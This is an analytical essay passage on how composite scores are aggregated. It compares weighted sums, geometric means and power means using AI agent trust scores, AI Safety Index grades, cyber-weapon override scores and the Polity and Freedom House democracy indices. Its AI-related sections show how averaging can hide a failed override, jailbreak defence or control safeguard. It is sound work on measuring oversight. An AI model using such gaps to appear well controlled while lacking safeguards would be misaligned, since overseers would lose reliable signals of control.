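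Nayak and colleagues set their pass mark at the weighted score of a reference weapon that only just meets the laws of war. Those laws require attackers to distinguish civilians from military targets and to keep civilian harm in proportion to the military advantage. For a target that is 85% likely to be civilian, the reference weapon scores 0.85 each on understanding, prediction, time and audit. On override it scores 1 − 1/15, or about 0.93, where 15 is an assumed minimum ratio of military advantage to harm. The pass mark is therefore 0.70 × 0.85 + 0.30 × 0.93, or 0.875.

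A weapon at least as good as the reference on every dimension will reach the pass mark, but so can a weapon that is worse on at least one dimension. The table applies the pass-mark test to each dimension, assuming full marks on the other four.

| Dimension | Weight | Reference rating (85% civilian) | Lowest rating that passes at 0.875 | Lowest rating that passes at 0.98 (wholly civilian) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
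| Understand | 0.25 | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.92 |
| Predict | 0.25 | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.92 |
| Override | 0.30 | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.93 |
| Time | 0.10 | 0.85 | 0 | 0.80 |
| Audit | 0.10 | 0.85 | 0 | 0.80 |

Nayak and colleagues discuss only one such case, the weapon that scores 0.60 on override and passes with 0.88. On their scale, 0.5 means an order to abort depends on a channel that may be unavailable during the operation, so 0.60 is only slightly better. The average can hide a worse failure on time or audit, because a weapon can score zero on either one and still pass with 0.90. A zero on time means the weapon's actions become irreversible as soon as the state can see them, and a zero on audit means no record of individual actions survives.

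The higher mark for wholly civilian targets removes most of the problem, because the reference weapon there already scores full marks on everything except override. A weapon with a weaker override therefore cannot make up the difference on other dimensions.

Nayak and colleagues propose checking each dimension separately, but their draft treaty language mentions only the total score. A state could therefore meet the score requirement in its defence with a weapon that had failed the check on override.

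They also write that "no dimension can be traded away for a higher total", because the score never falls when a rating rises. But that reason holds only if the other ratings stay the same. Cutting override by 0.1 lowers the total by 0.03, and raising understanding by 0.2 adds 0.05, so a state that does both gets a higher total even though it is less able to stop its weapon.

None of this affects their verdict on past operations. They rate eleven documented ones, from Stuxnet, which damaged Iranian centrifuges, to Volt Typhoon, a Chinese intrusion into American infrastructure. Volt Typhoon has the highest total, 0.66, but all eleven fall below the reference on every dimension, so they would fail under any of the usual rules. Masking would become a danger once states started designing weapons to pass, because they could put their effort into whichever dimensions were easiest to improve.

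### A trust score with ten components

*AgentAudit* (Nag, Sachita and colleagues, 2026), a framework developed at India's technology ministry, rates AI agents from 0 to 100 on ten components and combines the ratings in a weighted sum with fixed weights. Security has a weight of 0.08, so an agent that scored 0 on security and 100 on everything else would get 92. GPT-5 averaged 80.6 in the paper's tests.

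Nag and colleagues recognise this and cap the total at 30 if security, faithfulness to tool outputs, or consistency of execution is below 30. But low scores on the other seven components do not trigger the cap, so an agent could score zero on alignment, which covers its safety reasoning, and still get a total of 90.

Instruction integrity, meaning that an attacker has not altered the user's request, has one of the largest weights, 0.15, on the grounds that a failure there invalidates every later stage. This reason supports treating the component as a necessary condition. But total failure lowers the score by only 15 points, and the cap doesn't apply to this component.

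The security rating is itself a weighted sum over six types of attack. Jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to break its own rules, make up 20% of the security rating and therefore 1.6% of the total. If every jailbreak succeeded against an otherwise perfect agent, it would still score 98.4. In practice the total would probably fall further, but only because successful jailbreaks would lower other components too.

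### Nine AI companies under three rules

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, grades AI companies in six domains in its *AI Safety Index* (2026). Seven outside experts assess the evidence and give letter grades, although not every expert grades every domain. The institute averages the experts' grades for each domain and then averages the six domains, so each counts for one sixth of the total. On the index's scale, where A+ is 4.3 and F is 0, a company with an F in one domain and an A+ in the other five would average 3.58, a B+.

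Existential safety is the industry's weakest domain. It covers companies' plans for AI systems that match or exceed human abilities, including how they monitor and control their models internally, so it is the domain most closely related to human control. The table below converts the published letter grades for each domain back into numbers and combines them in three ways.

| Company | Existential safety | Published overall grade | Average of letters | Geometric mean | Minimum |
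|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | D+ | C+ (2.66) | 2.55 | 2.45 | 1.3 |
| OpenAI | D+ | C (2.28) | 2.10 | 2.05 | 1.3 |
| Google DeepMind | D | C (2.01) | 1.95 | 1.87 | 1.0 |
| Meta | F | D+ (1.32) | 1.05 | 0 | 0 |
| Z.ai | F | D- (0.88) | 0.57 | 0 | 0 |
| Alibaba Cloud | F | D- (0.87) | 0.68 | 0 | 0 |
| xAI | F | F (0.65) | 0.45 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek | F | F (0.47) | 0.23 | 0 | 0 |
| Mistral | F | F (0.33) | 0.12 | 0 | 0 |

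These figures approximate the published scores, because the institute appears to round its letters down. For instance, a score of 2.66 becomes a C+, just short of the 2.7 where a B- starts. Every average of the letters is therefore 0.06 to 0.31 below the published score, and Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud swap places.

Rounding matters much more for the geometric mean. Six companies have an F in existential safety, which counts as zero and makes their geometric means zero too. But an F can stand for any score from 0 up to just under 0.7. Meta's geometric mean would be about 0.80 if its true score in that domain were 0.1, and about 1.05 if it were 0.5. The zeros in the table therefore show how the rule treats a complete failure but do not establish that any of these companies failed completely.

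The choice of rule makes little difference to the top of the ranking. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind lead under all three rules, although Anthropic and OpenAI tie under the minimum. Their scores also barely change between the average and the geometric mean, because a D+ among Bs and Cs doesn't make their grades very uneven.

The average hides how little existential safety contributes to the overall grade. If Anthropic's score in that domain fell to zero, its published total would drop by less than 0.3, to about 2.4, and its overall grade would stay at C+. A reader who sees only "C+" cannot tell whether the company has a weak plan for controlling very capable AI or none at all. The Future of Life Institute publishes the domain grades directly beneath the overall grade and lists weak existential safety among its main findings, so the problem arises mainly when others quote the overall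 grade on its own.

### SaferAI's weighted criteria

The index lets its reviewers decide how much each indicator matters within a domain. SaferAI, a risk-management nonprofit, instead sets a weight for each of 65 criteria. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, use these criteria to rate the written safety commitments of twelve companies. They base the weights on each criterion's importance for managing risk and then take weighted averages, the practice that Munda and Nardo criticise. Four broad dimensions count equally towards the total.

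xAI and NVIDIA both score 16% overall. On risk treatment, which covers the measures that a company promises to take against the risks it finds, xAI gets only 5% and NVIDIA 14%. xAI makes up the difference with better marks for identifying and analysing risks. But identifying a risk does not reduce it, so it is doubtful that these strengths should offset the missing measures. The geometric mean would put NVIDIA slightly ahead, at 15% against 14%, and the minimum would put it clearly ahead, at 11% against 5%.

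Nested weights again mean that some failures barely affect the total. An earlier set of SaferAI ratings appears in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025). The search for previously unknown risks makes up 20% of a dimension that is worth 25% of the total, so it counts for 5% of the overall score. Anthropic got 0% for that search and 28% for the dimension. In principle, a company could score 95% overall without searching for unknown risks at all.

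### The case for adding

Index builders still have good reasons to add scores. *Ratings and rankings* gives transparency and simplicity as the usual ones. Anyone with a company's six domain scores can check its total by hand and work out how much an improvement in one domain would raise it. *Conditions and methods for creating composite indices of sustainable and inclusive wellbeing* adds that when the people affected help to choose the weights, the trade-offs are explicit and the score gains legitimacy. That benefit depends on their knowing that the weights set how much of a gain in one domain makes up for a loss in another. If they think they are voting on each domain's importance, then even with an easily read formula they have agreed to trade-offs they did not intend.

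**Averaging reduces the effect of rating errors.** Suppose a rater mistakenly gives System C (0.95, 0.95, 0.5) a contestability rating of 0.4 instead of 0.5. The average falls from 0.80 to 0.77, while the minimum falls from 0.5 to 0.4. If the errors in different components are independent and equally large, the typical error in an equally weighted average is the typical error in one rating divided by the square root of the number of components, or about a third as large with ten components. *A Reference-Free Score for Detecting Silent Reasoning Failures in Large Language Models* rejects the minimum partly because one miscalibrated component can dominate it.

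Averaging does not cancel out errors in the same direction. As a check on their scoring guide, Nayak and colleagues had three instances of a language model rate the same weapons independently. The three sets of ratings agreed closely with one another but were generally harsher than the paper's. For a hypothetical well-governed system, the paper's average over five dimensions was 0.91, above the pass mark of 0.875, while the model instances' averages were between 0.80 and 0.82, below it.

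One low rating moves an average only slightly, whether the rating is wrong or correct, so averaging both tolerates rating errors and masks failed safeguards. Index builders who distrust their raters therefore have a reason to add ratings, but they will miss some real failures.

How much it matters that an average can hide a failed safeguard depends on what the score is for. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) compares several aggregation rules for audits of AI agents, using all 64 combinations of three ratings. For predicting how many faults an audit would detect on average, the rank correlation is 0.78 for the mean, 0.86 for the minimum and 0.88 for the product. For predicting detection of the type of fault that the audit handles worst, the three are almost level, at 0.68, 0.69 and 0.71. The minimum's small advantage over the mean here is surprising, since one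 would expect it to do best on the worst case. The mean's more serious problem in this comparison is that it overstates how much assurance an audit gives, which matters more for deciding whether an audit is good enough than for ranking audits.

The wellbeing review found a similar pattern when it applied 17 methods to ten fictitious countries. Most methods gave similar rankings, and the differences were mainly among countries with unbalanced profiles. The choice of rule therefore matters less for an index of broadly similar countries than for a control score, because an AI system with one failed safeguard has an unbalanced profile.

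**Adding gives credit for partial progress.** In the table of AI companies, Meta has a better grade than Mistral in every domain except existential safety, where both have an F. Meta's average is 1.05 and Mistral's is 0.12, but the geometric mean and the minimum are zero for both. Under either of those two rules, a company with an F in existential safety would not raise its score by improving its risk assessments or whistleblower protections, and it might stop trying to improve them.

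Adding ratings rewards progress equally wherever it happens, so it encourages people to improve whatever is easiest to improve. The OECD handbook compares a country with values of 21, 1, 1 and 1 on four indicators with one that has 6 on all four. Both average 6, and a one-point gain on any indicator raises either country's average to 6.25. Under the geometric mean, the first country scores only 2.14, and raising one of its weak indicators by a point lifts its score by 19%, compared with 4% for the balanced country. A welfare agency with good staff but no appeals process would therefore have more reason to create one under the geometric mean, as long as its contestability rating was above zero. Under the average, it could raise its score just as much with more staff training.

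Sometimes the components are substitutes for each other. Stelling and colleagues give a company full marks for robust evaluations whether it does them itself or has outsiders do them. In such cases they take the higher of the two ratings, so even substitutes do not always need to be added.

Adding scores is correct when each component covers a separate share of the same job. If staff check 40% of decisions and an outside auditor checks a different 30%, people have checked 70% in total, and a one-point rise in either share offsets a one-point drop in the other. Oversight capacity, reversibility and contestability are not separate shares of one job.

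## How Polity and Freedom House add up democracy

Political scientists have argued for decades about what additive scores hide, and much of the argument concerns two indices of democracy. One is Polity, a dataset that the political scientist Ted Robert Gurr started in the 1970s. The other is *Freedom in the World*, a yearly report by Freedom House, an American nonprofit. Researchers used both to measure democracy, but *Why Choice Matters* (Giebler, Ruth and Tanneberg, 2018) recounts that Polity's founders mainly wanted to study patterns of political authority, and that Freedom House's ratings were never intended to meet the standards of scientific research.

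### The Polity formula

For each country and year, Polity's coders classify how the chief executive comes to power, what limits that executive faces, and how people take part in politics. Each classification adds points to a democracy score, an autocracy score, or neither.

| Component | Democracy points | Autocracy points | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competitiveness of executive recruitment | 2 for election, 1 for a transitional arrangement | 2 for selection, such as heredity | 4 |
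| Openness of executive recruitment | 1 if open | 1 if closed | 2 |
| Constraints on the chief executive | Up to 4 | Up to 3 | 7 |
| Competitiveness of participation | Up to 3 | Up to 2 | 5 |
| Regulation of participation | None | Up to 2 | 2 |
| **Total** | **10** | **10** | **20** |

The Polity score is the democracy score minus the autocracy score, so it runs from −10 to +10.

Subtracting the autocracy score from the democracy score makes some steps larger than others. Coders place executive constraints on a seven-step scale. Moving up one step usually adds one point, but moving from the third step to the fourth adds two, because the country loses an autocracy point and gains a democracy point. Replacing a selected executive with a transitional arrangement adds three points, not counting openness. These are exchange rates in Munda and Nardo's sense, and they seem hard to justify as a deliberate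 choice.

Two very different regimes can get the same score, such as a country that freely elects a president who then faces few limits and a country whose hereditary ruler can do nothing without parliament's consent.

| Component | Elected president, few limits | Hereditary ruler, strong parliament |
|---|---|---|
| Competitiveness of recruitment | +2 | −2 |
| Openness of recruitment | +1 | −1 |
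| Constraints on the executive | −1 | +4 |
| Competitiveness of participation | +2 | +3 |
| Regulation of participation | 0 | 0 |
| **Democracy minus autocracy** | **5 − 1 = 4** | **7 − 3 = 4** |

Citizens of the first country can replace their leader but can't do much to restrain one in office. Citizens of the second have the opposite problem. Someone who sees only the two 4s can't tell which country is which, or even that either is weak on a particular component.

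There are other ways to reach 4. Recruitment as a whole can contribute +3, +2, −2 or −3. Constraints can contribute anything from −3 to +4 except 0, and participation contributes +1, +2 or +3 where rival groups compete openly and the state restricts none of them. At least seven combinations of these values add up to 4.

In *Double Take*, Gleditsch and Ward (1997) tested whether the components of Polity's democracy score behave as its formula assumes, and found that they do not. The score fundamentally reflected constraints on the chief executive. Recruitment and participation were extraneous in the data, although both are central to democratic theory.

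The weights alone don't explain this, since constraints account for only 7 of the 20 points. A likely reason is that countries with well-constrained executives mostly elect them too, so the elections add little information once the constraints are known. If so, the recruitment component matters mainly in the unusual countries that have one without the other, such as the pair in the table. Likewise, if agencies with attentive staff usually also had good appeals processes, a control index would mostly track staff attention, and few people would notice until they had to rate a system like System A.

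Gleditsch and Ward conclude that overlooking the categorical nature of the data is a mistake, and that researchers would learn more from the underlying patterns of authority. The codes for "hereditary" and "elected", for example, are labels for different kinds of arrangement more than they are quantities.

Polity2, a version of the Polity score that researchers use for comparisons over time, assigns 0 to a country whose central government has collapsed. Zero is the middle of the scale, so a country with no working government ranks above a stable dictatorship and level with a mixed regime. The 0 replaces a code that would leave a gap in the series, but it doesn't describe how the country is governed.

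A high pass mark limits masking in Polity. Many researchers count a country as a democracy if it scores 6 or more. A country with a hereditary ruler and full marks on everything else gets 4. A country with unlimited executive power and full marks elsewhere gets 3, and so does one that represses all opposition but elects and constrains its executive. Because Polity has only a few components, each with a large weight, the pass mark excludes countries that fail completely on any of the three main dimensions. This protection disappears when researchers treat the score as a continuous scale, because two countries that score 4 then look equal even if only one of them has such a failure.

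The series has also fallen behind. The latest version, Polity5, came out in 2020 and covers the years to 2018.

### Freedom House's points and statuses

Freedom House still publishes its ratings every year. The 2026 edition covers 195 countries and 13 territories, and Freedom House (2026) scores each on 25 questions worth 0 to 4 points. Ten questions concern political rights, such as whether voters freely elected the head of government, and add up to at most 40 points. The other 15 concern civil liberties, such as whether the media are free and the judiciary is independent, and add up to at most 60.

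The status of Free, Partly Free or Not Free takes another step, because it gives the two totals equal weight. Until the 2020 edition Freedom House showed this step openly, by converting each total into a rating from 1 (best) to 7 and averaging the two ratings. The ratings no longer appear among the findings, but Freedom House's *FAQ* confirms that the underlying formula is identical. The conversion is as follows:

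| Rating | Political rights total | Civil liberties total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36–40 | 53–60 |
| 2 | 30–35 | 44–52 |
| 3 | 24–29 | 35–43 |
| 4 | 18–23 | 26–34 |
| 5 | 12–17 | 17–25 |
| 6 | 6–11 | 8–16 |
| 7 | 0–5 | 0–7 |

An average of 2.5 or better makes a country Free, 3 to 5 makes it Partly Free, and anything worse makes it Not Free.

A country that gets 3 points on every question has 30 points for political rights and 45 for civil liberties. These convert to ratings of 2 and 2, so it is Free. If its government takes over or silences all independent media, the score for that question drops from 3 to 0, which lowers civil liberties to 42 points and changes that rating to 3. The two ratings then average 2.5, and the country is still Free. If it also loses its independent judiciary and its freedom of assembly, civil liberties fall to 36 points, but the country stays Free because 36 still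 converts to a 3.

A second country starts from the same scores and loses one point on each of three questions, one about political rights and two about civil liberties. Its totals fall to 29 for political rights and 43 for civil liberties, which give it a rating of 3 on each, and it becomes Partly Free. The country that lost only its free media has the same combined score, 72 out of 100, but remains Free.

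This is partly because addition treats a 3-point loss on one right the same as three 1-point losses on different rights. The bands also contribute, because losses change a country's status only if it was close enough to the edge of a band to cross it.

Elections are no exception under the formula. Take a country with perfect scores, and set all three questions about the electoral process to 0. Set to 0 as well the question of whether the opposition can gain power through elections, and the question of whether elected representatives determine policy. Political rights fall to 20, a rating of 4. With a civil liberties rating of 1, the average is 2.5, which is Free. (Freedom House also has a separate label, "electoral democracy", with its own minimum for elections, and this country would not get it.)

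No real country looks like that. Masking is rarer in practice than the arithmetic allows, partly because Freedom House's questions overlap. Analysts who rate an election consider whether candidates had fair access to the media, and those who rate safeguards against corruption consider whether the media report it. A government that silences the press would therefore probably lose points on several questions.

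Freedom House normally caps the score for whether elected leaders determine policy at the average of the scores for electing the head of government and electing the legislature. An unelected government therefore gets no credit for running the country efficiently. The cap is a small departure from adding, since it applies to only one question and Freedom House then adds the capped score to the others. It reflects the idea that one kind of success is worth little without another. A designer of a control score could do the same, for example by capping the rating for reversing errors at the rating for noticing them.

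Under a further question, analysts can subtract up to 4 points if a government is deliberately changing a territory's ethnic composition to destroy a culture or tip the political balance. On its own, the full deduction would take a country with a perfect political rights score from 40 points to 36, which still converts to a rating of 1. A worse rating would again have to come from lower scores on other questions, such as those on physical security and equal treatment, where forced removals also count against a country.

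### Three tests for an index

The political scientists Munck and Verkuilen published the most influential criticism of these indices in 2002. They divide building an index into three tasks. **Conceptualization** means deciding which attributes belong to democracy and arranging them logically, without counting the same thing twice or putting unrelated things under one heading. **Measurement** means choosing indicators and scales, and publishing the coding rules and the detailed ratings so that others can check them. **Aggregation** means deciding how far to combine the ratings and by what rule, which should follow from a theory of how the attributes relate.

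They criticize Polity's concept as too thin because it leaves out the right to vote. Switzerland scores 10 from 1848 onwards, although women there couldn't vote in national elections until 1971. The concept is also redundant. Two of its components describe executive recruitment and two describe participation, so adding them can count one fact twice. Polity does much better on measurement, with clear coding rules and published ratings for each component, which allowed Gleditsch and Ward to break the score down into its parts.

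Freedom House has the opposite fault, in their view, because its concept includes too much. The 2026 questions still cover property rights, economic exploitation and freedom from war. A researcher who wants to know whether democracies fight fewer civil wars can't use a measure that already deducts points for civil war. Some headings also combine unlike things. One question under "Rule of Law" covers police brutality, prison conditions, violent crime and insurgency.

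Critics of Freedom House's measurement objected that outsiders could see the ratings but not how analysts had reached them. Freedom House has since partly addressed this by publishing scores for all 25 indicators from 2013 onwards and totals for the seven subcategories from 2006, so readers can now see when a fairly high total includes a zero. Only the summary figures are available for the decades before 2006.

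Munck and Verkuilen object that Polity and Freedom House both add scores without a theory that justifies adding them. Nobody has explained why a point for trade unions should offset a point for the courts, or why an election should be worth half as much as full constraints on the executive. These trade-offs may be right, but whoever chose the formula has to justify them. Equal weights need justification too, because they also determine how much of one component makes up for a loss in another.

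Schneider (2010), in *Issues in Measuring Political Regimes*, argues that index builders often neglect to ask whether their way of combining scores preserves the logical structure of their concept. He defines a minimum democracy, for example, as a country that has both a democratically elected government and a reasonably well-functioning state. The hereditary ruler with a strong parliament does not govern a democracy by that definition. The elected president with few limits may, though perhaps not a liberal democracy, which for Schneider also requires respect for formal rules. The collapsed state fails the definition. This classification is quite different from Polity's scores of 4, 4 and 0 for the three cases.

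He also argues that authoritarian rule is more than the absence of democratic traits. Polity scores autocracy separately, which fits that view, but subtracting that score from the democracy score discards the information. A country with a democracy score of 5 and an autocracy score of 1 gets the same result, 4, as a country with scores of 7 and 3.

Boese (2019), in *How (not) to measure democracy*, compared Polity2 and Freedom House with the Varieties of Democracy project (V-Dem), whose electoral democracy index is part sum and part product. She found V-Dem better in its definition of democracy, its measurement scale and the theoretical justification of its aggregation, but the three indices agreed closely on the observations they all cover. If formulas with weaker and stronger justifications give similar scores, a reader might wonder whether the justification matters.

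### What defenders of the indices can answer

One argument for keeping the existing formula is that a better one introduced today would break the series, unless someone could apply it to all the old ratings. Freedom House has country statuses going back to its 1973 edition, and it changes its method in small steps to keep the years comparable. In the 2018 edition it dropped a question that had given points to traditional monarchies for consulting the public, and the change affected very few countries.

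Freedom House's analysts start from the previous year's scores and typically change one only if an event during the year warrants it, such as a crackdown on the media. They register gradual changes only occasionally. This keeps the scores from changing with each new analyst, but it captures coups better than the slow erosion of democracy. A score for human control over AI that used this rule could miss the gradual loss of control that Kulveit and colleagues worry about.

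Another reply is that additive scores still track trends. Coppedge, Edgell and colleagues, several of whom lead V-Dem, note that several measures with radically different methods have shown the same global decline in democracy over the past decade. This agreement is good evidence that the decline isn't a product of one aggregation rule, but weaker evidence that the decline is real, because most of these measures rely at least partly on experts' judgments, and experts could share a bias. The political scientists Little and Meng had questioned the decline for that reason.

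A global trend also averages over many countries, and losses and gains can cancel within a single country. If a government loses 2 points for weakening the courts and gains 2 for reducing corruption, its Freedom House total stays the same, so a plot of the total doesn't show that the courts lost much of their independence that year.

Treier and Jackman (2008), in *Democracy as a Latent Variable*, estimated the measurement error in the Polity scale and found it considerable, so a one-point change may be noise.

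Freedom House answers the question of whether anyone can measure freedom by saying that some comparisons are clear. It notes that people in North Korea are less free than people in Finland, and that Romania was freer in 2005 than in 1985. Both claims are plainly true, but any sensible rule for combining ratings would get them right.

### Why high correlation settles so little

Finland does better than North Korea on almost every component. When one country does at least as well as another on every component, the average, product and minimum all rank it at least as high, so such pairs don't show which rule is correct. The rules can rank two countries in opposite orders only when each does better on some component, which is also when a rule is needed to compare them.

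A correlation across all countries combines both kinds of pair, and the easy pairs largely determine the result. Suppose each of 95 countries has equal ratings on all its components, and the countries are spread evenly from 0 to 1. The average and the minimum are then identical for each country. Add five countries with System A's ratings of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1. Their average is 0.63 and their minimum is 0.1, a difference of more than half the scale, but the correlation between the two rules across all 100 countries is still about 0.92.

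That figure obscures five countries that rank in the upper half or near the bottom depending on the rule. An index builder could report it and conclude that the choice of rule barely matters, because the choice makes no difference for the other 95 countries, which are even.

Russia's Polity and Freedom House scores moved apart during the 1990s and had completely diverged by the turn of the century. The Washington Post's *How do you measure democracy* plots them as though they belonged to two different countries, one improving and one declining. The Polity scores fit events such as the Russian parliament's successful resistance to the president's unpopular choice of prime minister, while the Freedom House scores fit developments such as restrictions on the media and growing presidential power.

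Both indices add up their component scores, so the disagreement in this case comes from what each one counts and how heavily, not from the aggregation rule. Polity has no component for media freedom, while Freedom House has a question devoted to it and considers the media in several others. As with different aggregation rules, two indices with different weights can only diverge like this if a country does well on some components and badly on others.

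A more informative check would leave out every pair in which one country is at least as good as the other on all components, and then count how often two rules order the remaining pairs differently. Among the three benefit systems, this leaves out C and A, because C is better on every component and every rule ranks it above A. The other two pairs are mixed. C has better staff than B, but B has better appeals, and A and B are also each better on some component. The average orders both of these pairs differently from the minimum.

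## Multiplicative scores: products, geometric means and power means

An additive score lets a gain on one component make up for a loss on another at a fixed rate. In a multiplicative score, that rate depends on how high each component is. A zero on any component makes the whole score zero, so a system with full marks on everything except one safeguard, which scores zero, can no longer outrank a system that is mediocre throughout.

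Multiplying also makes a gain on one component worth more when the others are high. Suppose a welfare agency raises its reversibility rating from 0.5 to 0.6. If oversight capacity and contestability are both 0.9, the product rises from 0.405 to 0.486, a gain of 0.081. If both are 0.3, it rises from 0.045 to 0.054, a ninth as much. The average rises by 0.033 in either case.

### Why index builders take the root

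A raw product can shrink severely as components are added. A system rated 0.9 on every component scores 0.73 with three components and 0.35 with ten, while its geometric mean stays at 0.9. Raw products with different numbers of components therefore cannot be compared, unless the score is meant to be the probability that independent components all work.

A product also rewards missing data, because leaving out any factor below 1 raises it. If the agency behind System B (0.6, 0.6, 0.6) withheld its contestability rating and the index builder skipped it, the product would rise from 0.22 to 0.36, while the geometric mean would stay at 0.60. Withholding a rating would still raise the geometric mean if that rating was below the geometric mean of the others, but the average can be raised in the same way.

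Munck, one of the two critics who faulted Polity and Freedom House for adding without a theory, built his own Electoral Democracy Index (distinct from V-Dem's index of the same name) by multiplying ratings without taking a root. The ratings cover the right to vote, clean elections, free elections, and whether elected people hold the main public offices. If a coup removes every elected office-holder, the score falls to zero, even if citizens still have a legal right to vote. That seems correct, since a vote achieves little if the winner can't take office. But a country with 0.75 on all four components scores only 0.32, which a reader could easily mistake for near-dictatorship. Taking the fourth root would give 0.75.

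The Democracy Matrix, a project that recombines V-Dem's expert ratings, uses geometric means at its upper levels, where it combines ratings of political institutions and of dimensions such as freedom and equality. It uses raw products sparingly, because they shrink scores, and mostly to apply discounts. For example, it multiplies a country's core score by a context factor that runs from 0.5 to 1, so the worst possible context reduces a core score of 0.8 to 0.4 rather than zero. A second factor, for trade-offs between democratic values, runs from 0.75 to 1 and can lower a country's score by at most a quarter.

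A factor that can't go below 0.5 no longer works as a necessary condition, so it suits components that make control more reliable but aren't essential to it. For example, an index builder who thinks an outside auditor is helpful but dispensable could multiply the control score by a factor between 0.75 and 1, depending on the quality of the audit.

### How much compensation remains

With equal weights, the geometric mean stays constant when a small percentage fall in one component is offset by about the same percentage rise in another. In points, the rise needed is therefore the loss multiplied by the ratio of the second component's rating to the first's. In System A (0.9, 0.9, 0.1), a small loss of contestability needs a gain in reversibility nine times as large as the loss. In System C (0.95, 0.95, 0.5), the gain needed is about twice the loss.

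Neglecting a weak component therefore lowers the score more, but strong components can still partly compensate for it. System C scores higher than B despite its weaker contestability, and would still do so if that rating fell from 0.5 to 0.25.

The pass-mark test for additive scores has a multiplicative version. If a component has weight *w* and all the others have full marks, its lowest passing rating under a pass mark of *T* is *T* raised to the power 1/*w*. With equal weights:

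| Number of components | Pass mark 0.80: average | Pass mark 0.80: geometric mean | Pass mark 0.90: average | Pass mark 0.90: geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.40 | 0.51 | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.41 | 0.60 | 0.66 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.11 | 0 | 0.35 |

The geometric mean is stricter than the arithmetic mean, but the difference is modest with three components. With ten components, a system with no appeals process fails, but one with a nearly useless appeals process can still score 0.80.

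The same is true of Nayak and colleagues' score for cyber weapons. If they replaced their weighted sum with a weighted geometric mean, the reference weapon for a target that is 85% likely to be civilian would score 0.874, almost the same as now. The weapon with 0.60 on override and full marks elsewhere would drop to 0.858 and fail. But a weapon could still pass with 0.64 on override, or with 0.27 on the time available to intervene.

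Even the geometric mean dilutes a single failure when there are many components. *A Reference-Free Score for Detecting Silent Reasoning Failures in Large Language Models* scores chains of reasoning, in which one bad step can ruin the answer. If one step out of twenty gets 0.1 and the rest get 1, the geometric mean is 0.89. The paper therefore uses a weighted average of the geometric mean and the lowest step score. With equal weights, this chain would score 0.50.

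For its overall score, the same paper derives the geometric mean from a few requirements. The score *f* must change smoothly, rise when a component rises, and go to zero when any component does. In addition, a 1% rise in component *i* must always raise the score by the same percentage, *w*ᵢ. In symbols, the last requirement is

∂ log *f* / ∂ log *x*ᵢ = *w*ᵢ

Integrating gives log *f* = *w*₁ log *x*₁ + … + *w*ₙ log *x*ₙ plus a constant. Perfect ratings must give a score of 1, so the constant is zero and *f* is the weighted geometric mean of the ratings.

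The requirement of a fixed percentage response singles out the geometric mean, since the minimum also meets the requirement about zeros. Someone who thinks a component should matter more as it approaches zero, even in percentage terms, can reasonably reject the fixed percentage response and still want a zero in any component to make the whole score zero.

### Setting the amount of compensation with an exponent

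The power mean is a family of averages that includes the rules discussed so far. With equal weights and an exponent *p*, it is

*M*ₚ = [(*x*₁ᵖ + … + *x*ₙᵖ) / *n*]^(1/*p*)

An exponent of 1 gives the ordinary average. The formula is undefined at 0, but as *p* approaches 0 the result approaches the geometric mean. An exponent of −1 gives the harmonic mean, and as *p* goes to minus infinity the result approaches the minimum. The lower the exponent, the less high ratings can compensate for low ones.

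With an exponent of −1, System A scores 3 / (1/0.9 + 1/0.9 + 1/0.1) = 3 / 12.22 = 0.25. The rating of 0.1 contributes 10 of the 12.22 in the denominator, so it largely determines the score. B scores 0.60 at every exponent because its ratings are all the same. C scores 3 / (1/0.95 + 1/0.95 + 1/0.5) = 0.73.

| Exponent | A | B | C | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (average) | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.80 | C, A, B |
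| 0.5 | 0.54 | 0.60 | 0.78 | C, B, A |
| 0 (geometric mean) | 0.43 | 0.60 | 0.77 | C, B, A |
| −1 (harmonic mean) | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.73 | C, B, A |
| −5 | 0.12 | 0.60 | 0.61 | C, B, A |
| −10 | 0.11 | 0.60 | 0.56 | B, C, A |
| −∞ (minimum) | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.50 | B, C, A |

A falls behind B once the exponent drops to about 0.8, so a slight departure from the average reverses their order. C stays ahead of B until the exponent drops to about −5.8. An official who is sure only that the right exponent lies between −5 and 0.7 can therefore still rank all three systems.

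Economists describe the same choice by the elasticity of substitution, which is 1 / (1 − *p*). It is infinite for the average, 1 for the geometric mean, 0.5 for the harmonic mean and 0 for the minimum.

### A measure of general intelligence that varies the exponent

*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (Fourati, 2025) uses power means to measure artificial general intelligence (AGI). Dan Hendrycks and colleagues had scored OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) and GPT-5 (2025) on ten cognitive abilities, such as mathematics, working memory and visual processing, and averaged each model's scores. Fourati objects that a model could completely lack one of the abilities and still look general on this measure. He calculates the power mean at every exponent from 1 down to −1 and averages over the range.

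| Exponent | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27 | 58 |
| 0.5 | 16 | 50 |
| 0 | 0 | 16 |
| −0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Averaged from −1 to 1 | 7 | 24 |

GPT-5 scores zero for storing long-term memories, so its geometric mean should be zero. It is 16 because Fourati replaces every zero with 0.000001 to keep the formula from breaking down. With ten equally weighted abilities, a replacement a thousand times larger would double the score to about 32, and one a thousand times smaller would halve it to about 8, even though GPT-5's memory rating would still be zero.

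The floor also affects how much an improvement raises the score. Fourati considers a hypothetical successor that scores 30 on memory storage and is otherwise identical to GPT-5. Its average would rise by 3 points to 61, but its geometric mean would rise from 16 to about 55.

Averaging over many exponents still requires choosing the ends of the range. Without a floor, a model with a single zero scores zero at every exponent of 0 or below, which is half of Fourati's range. Its final score therefore can't exceed half its ordinary average, or 29 for GPT-5. If the range ran from −3 to 1, GPT-5's score would fall from 24 to about 12.

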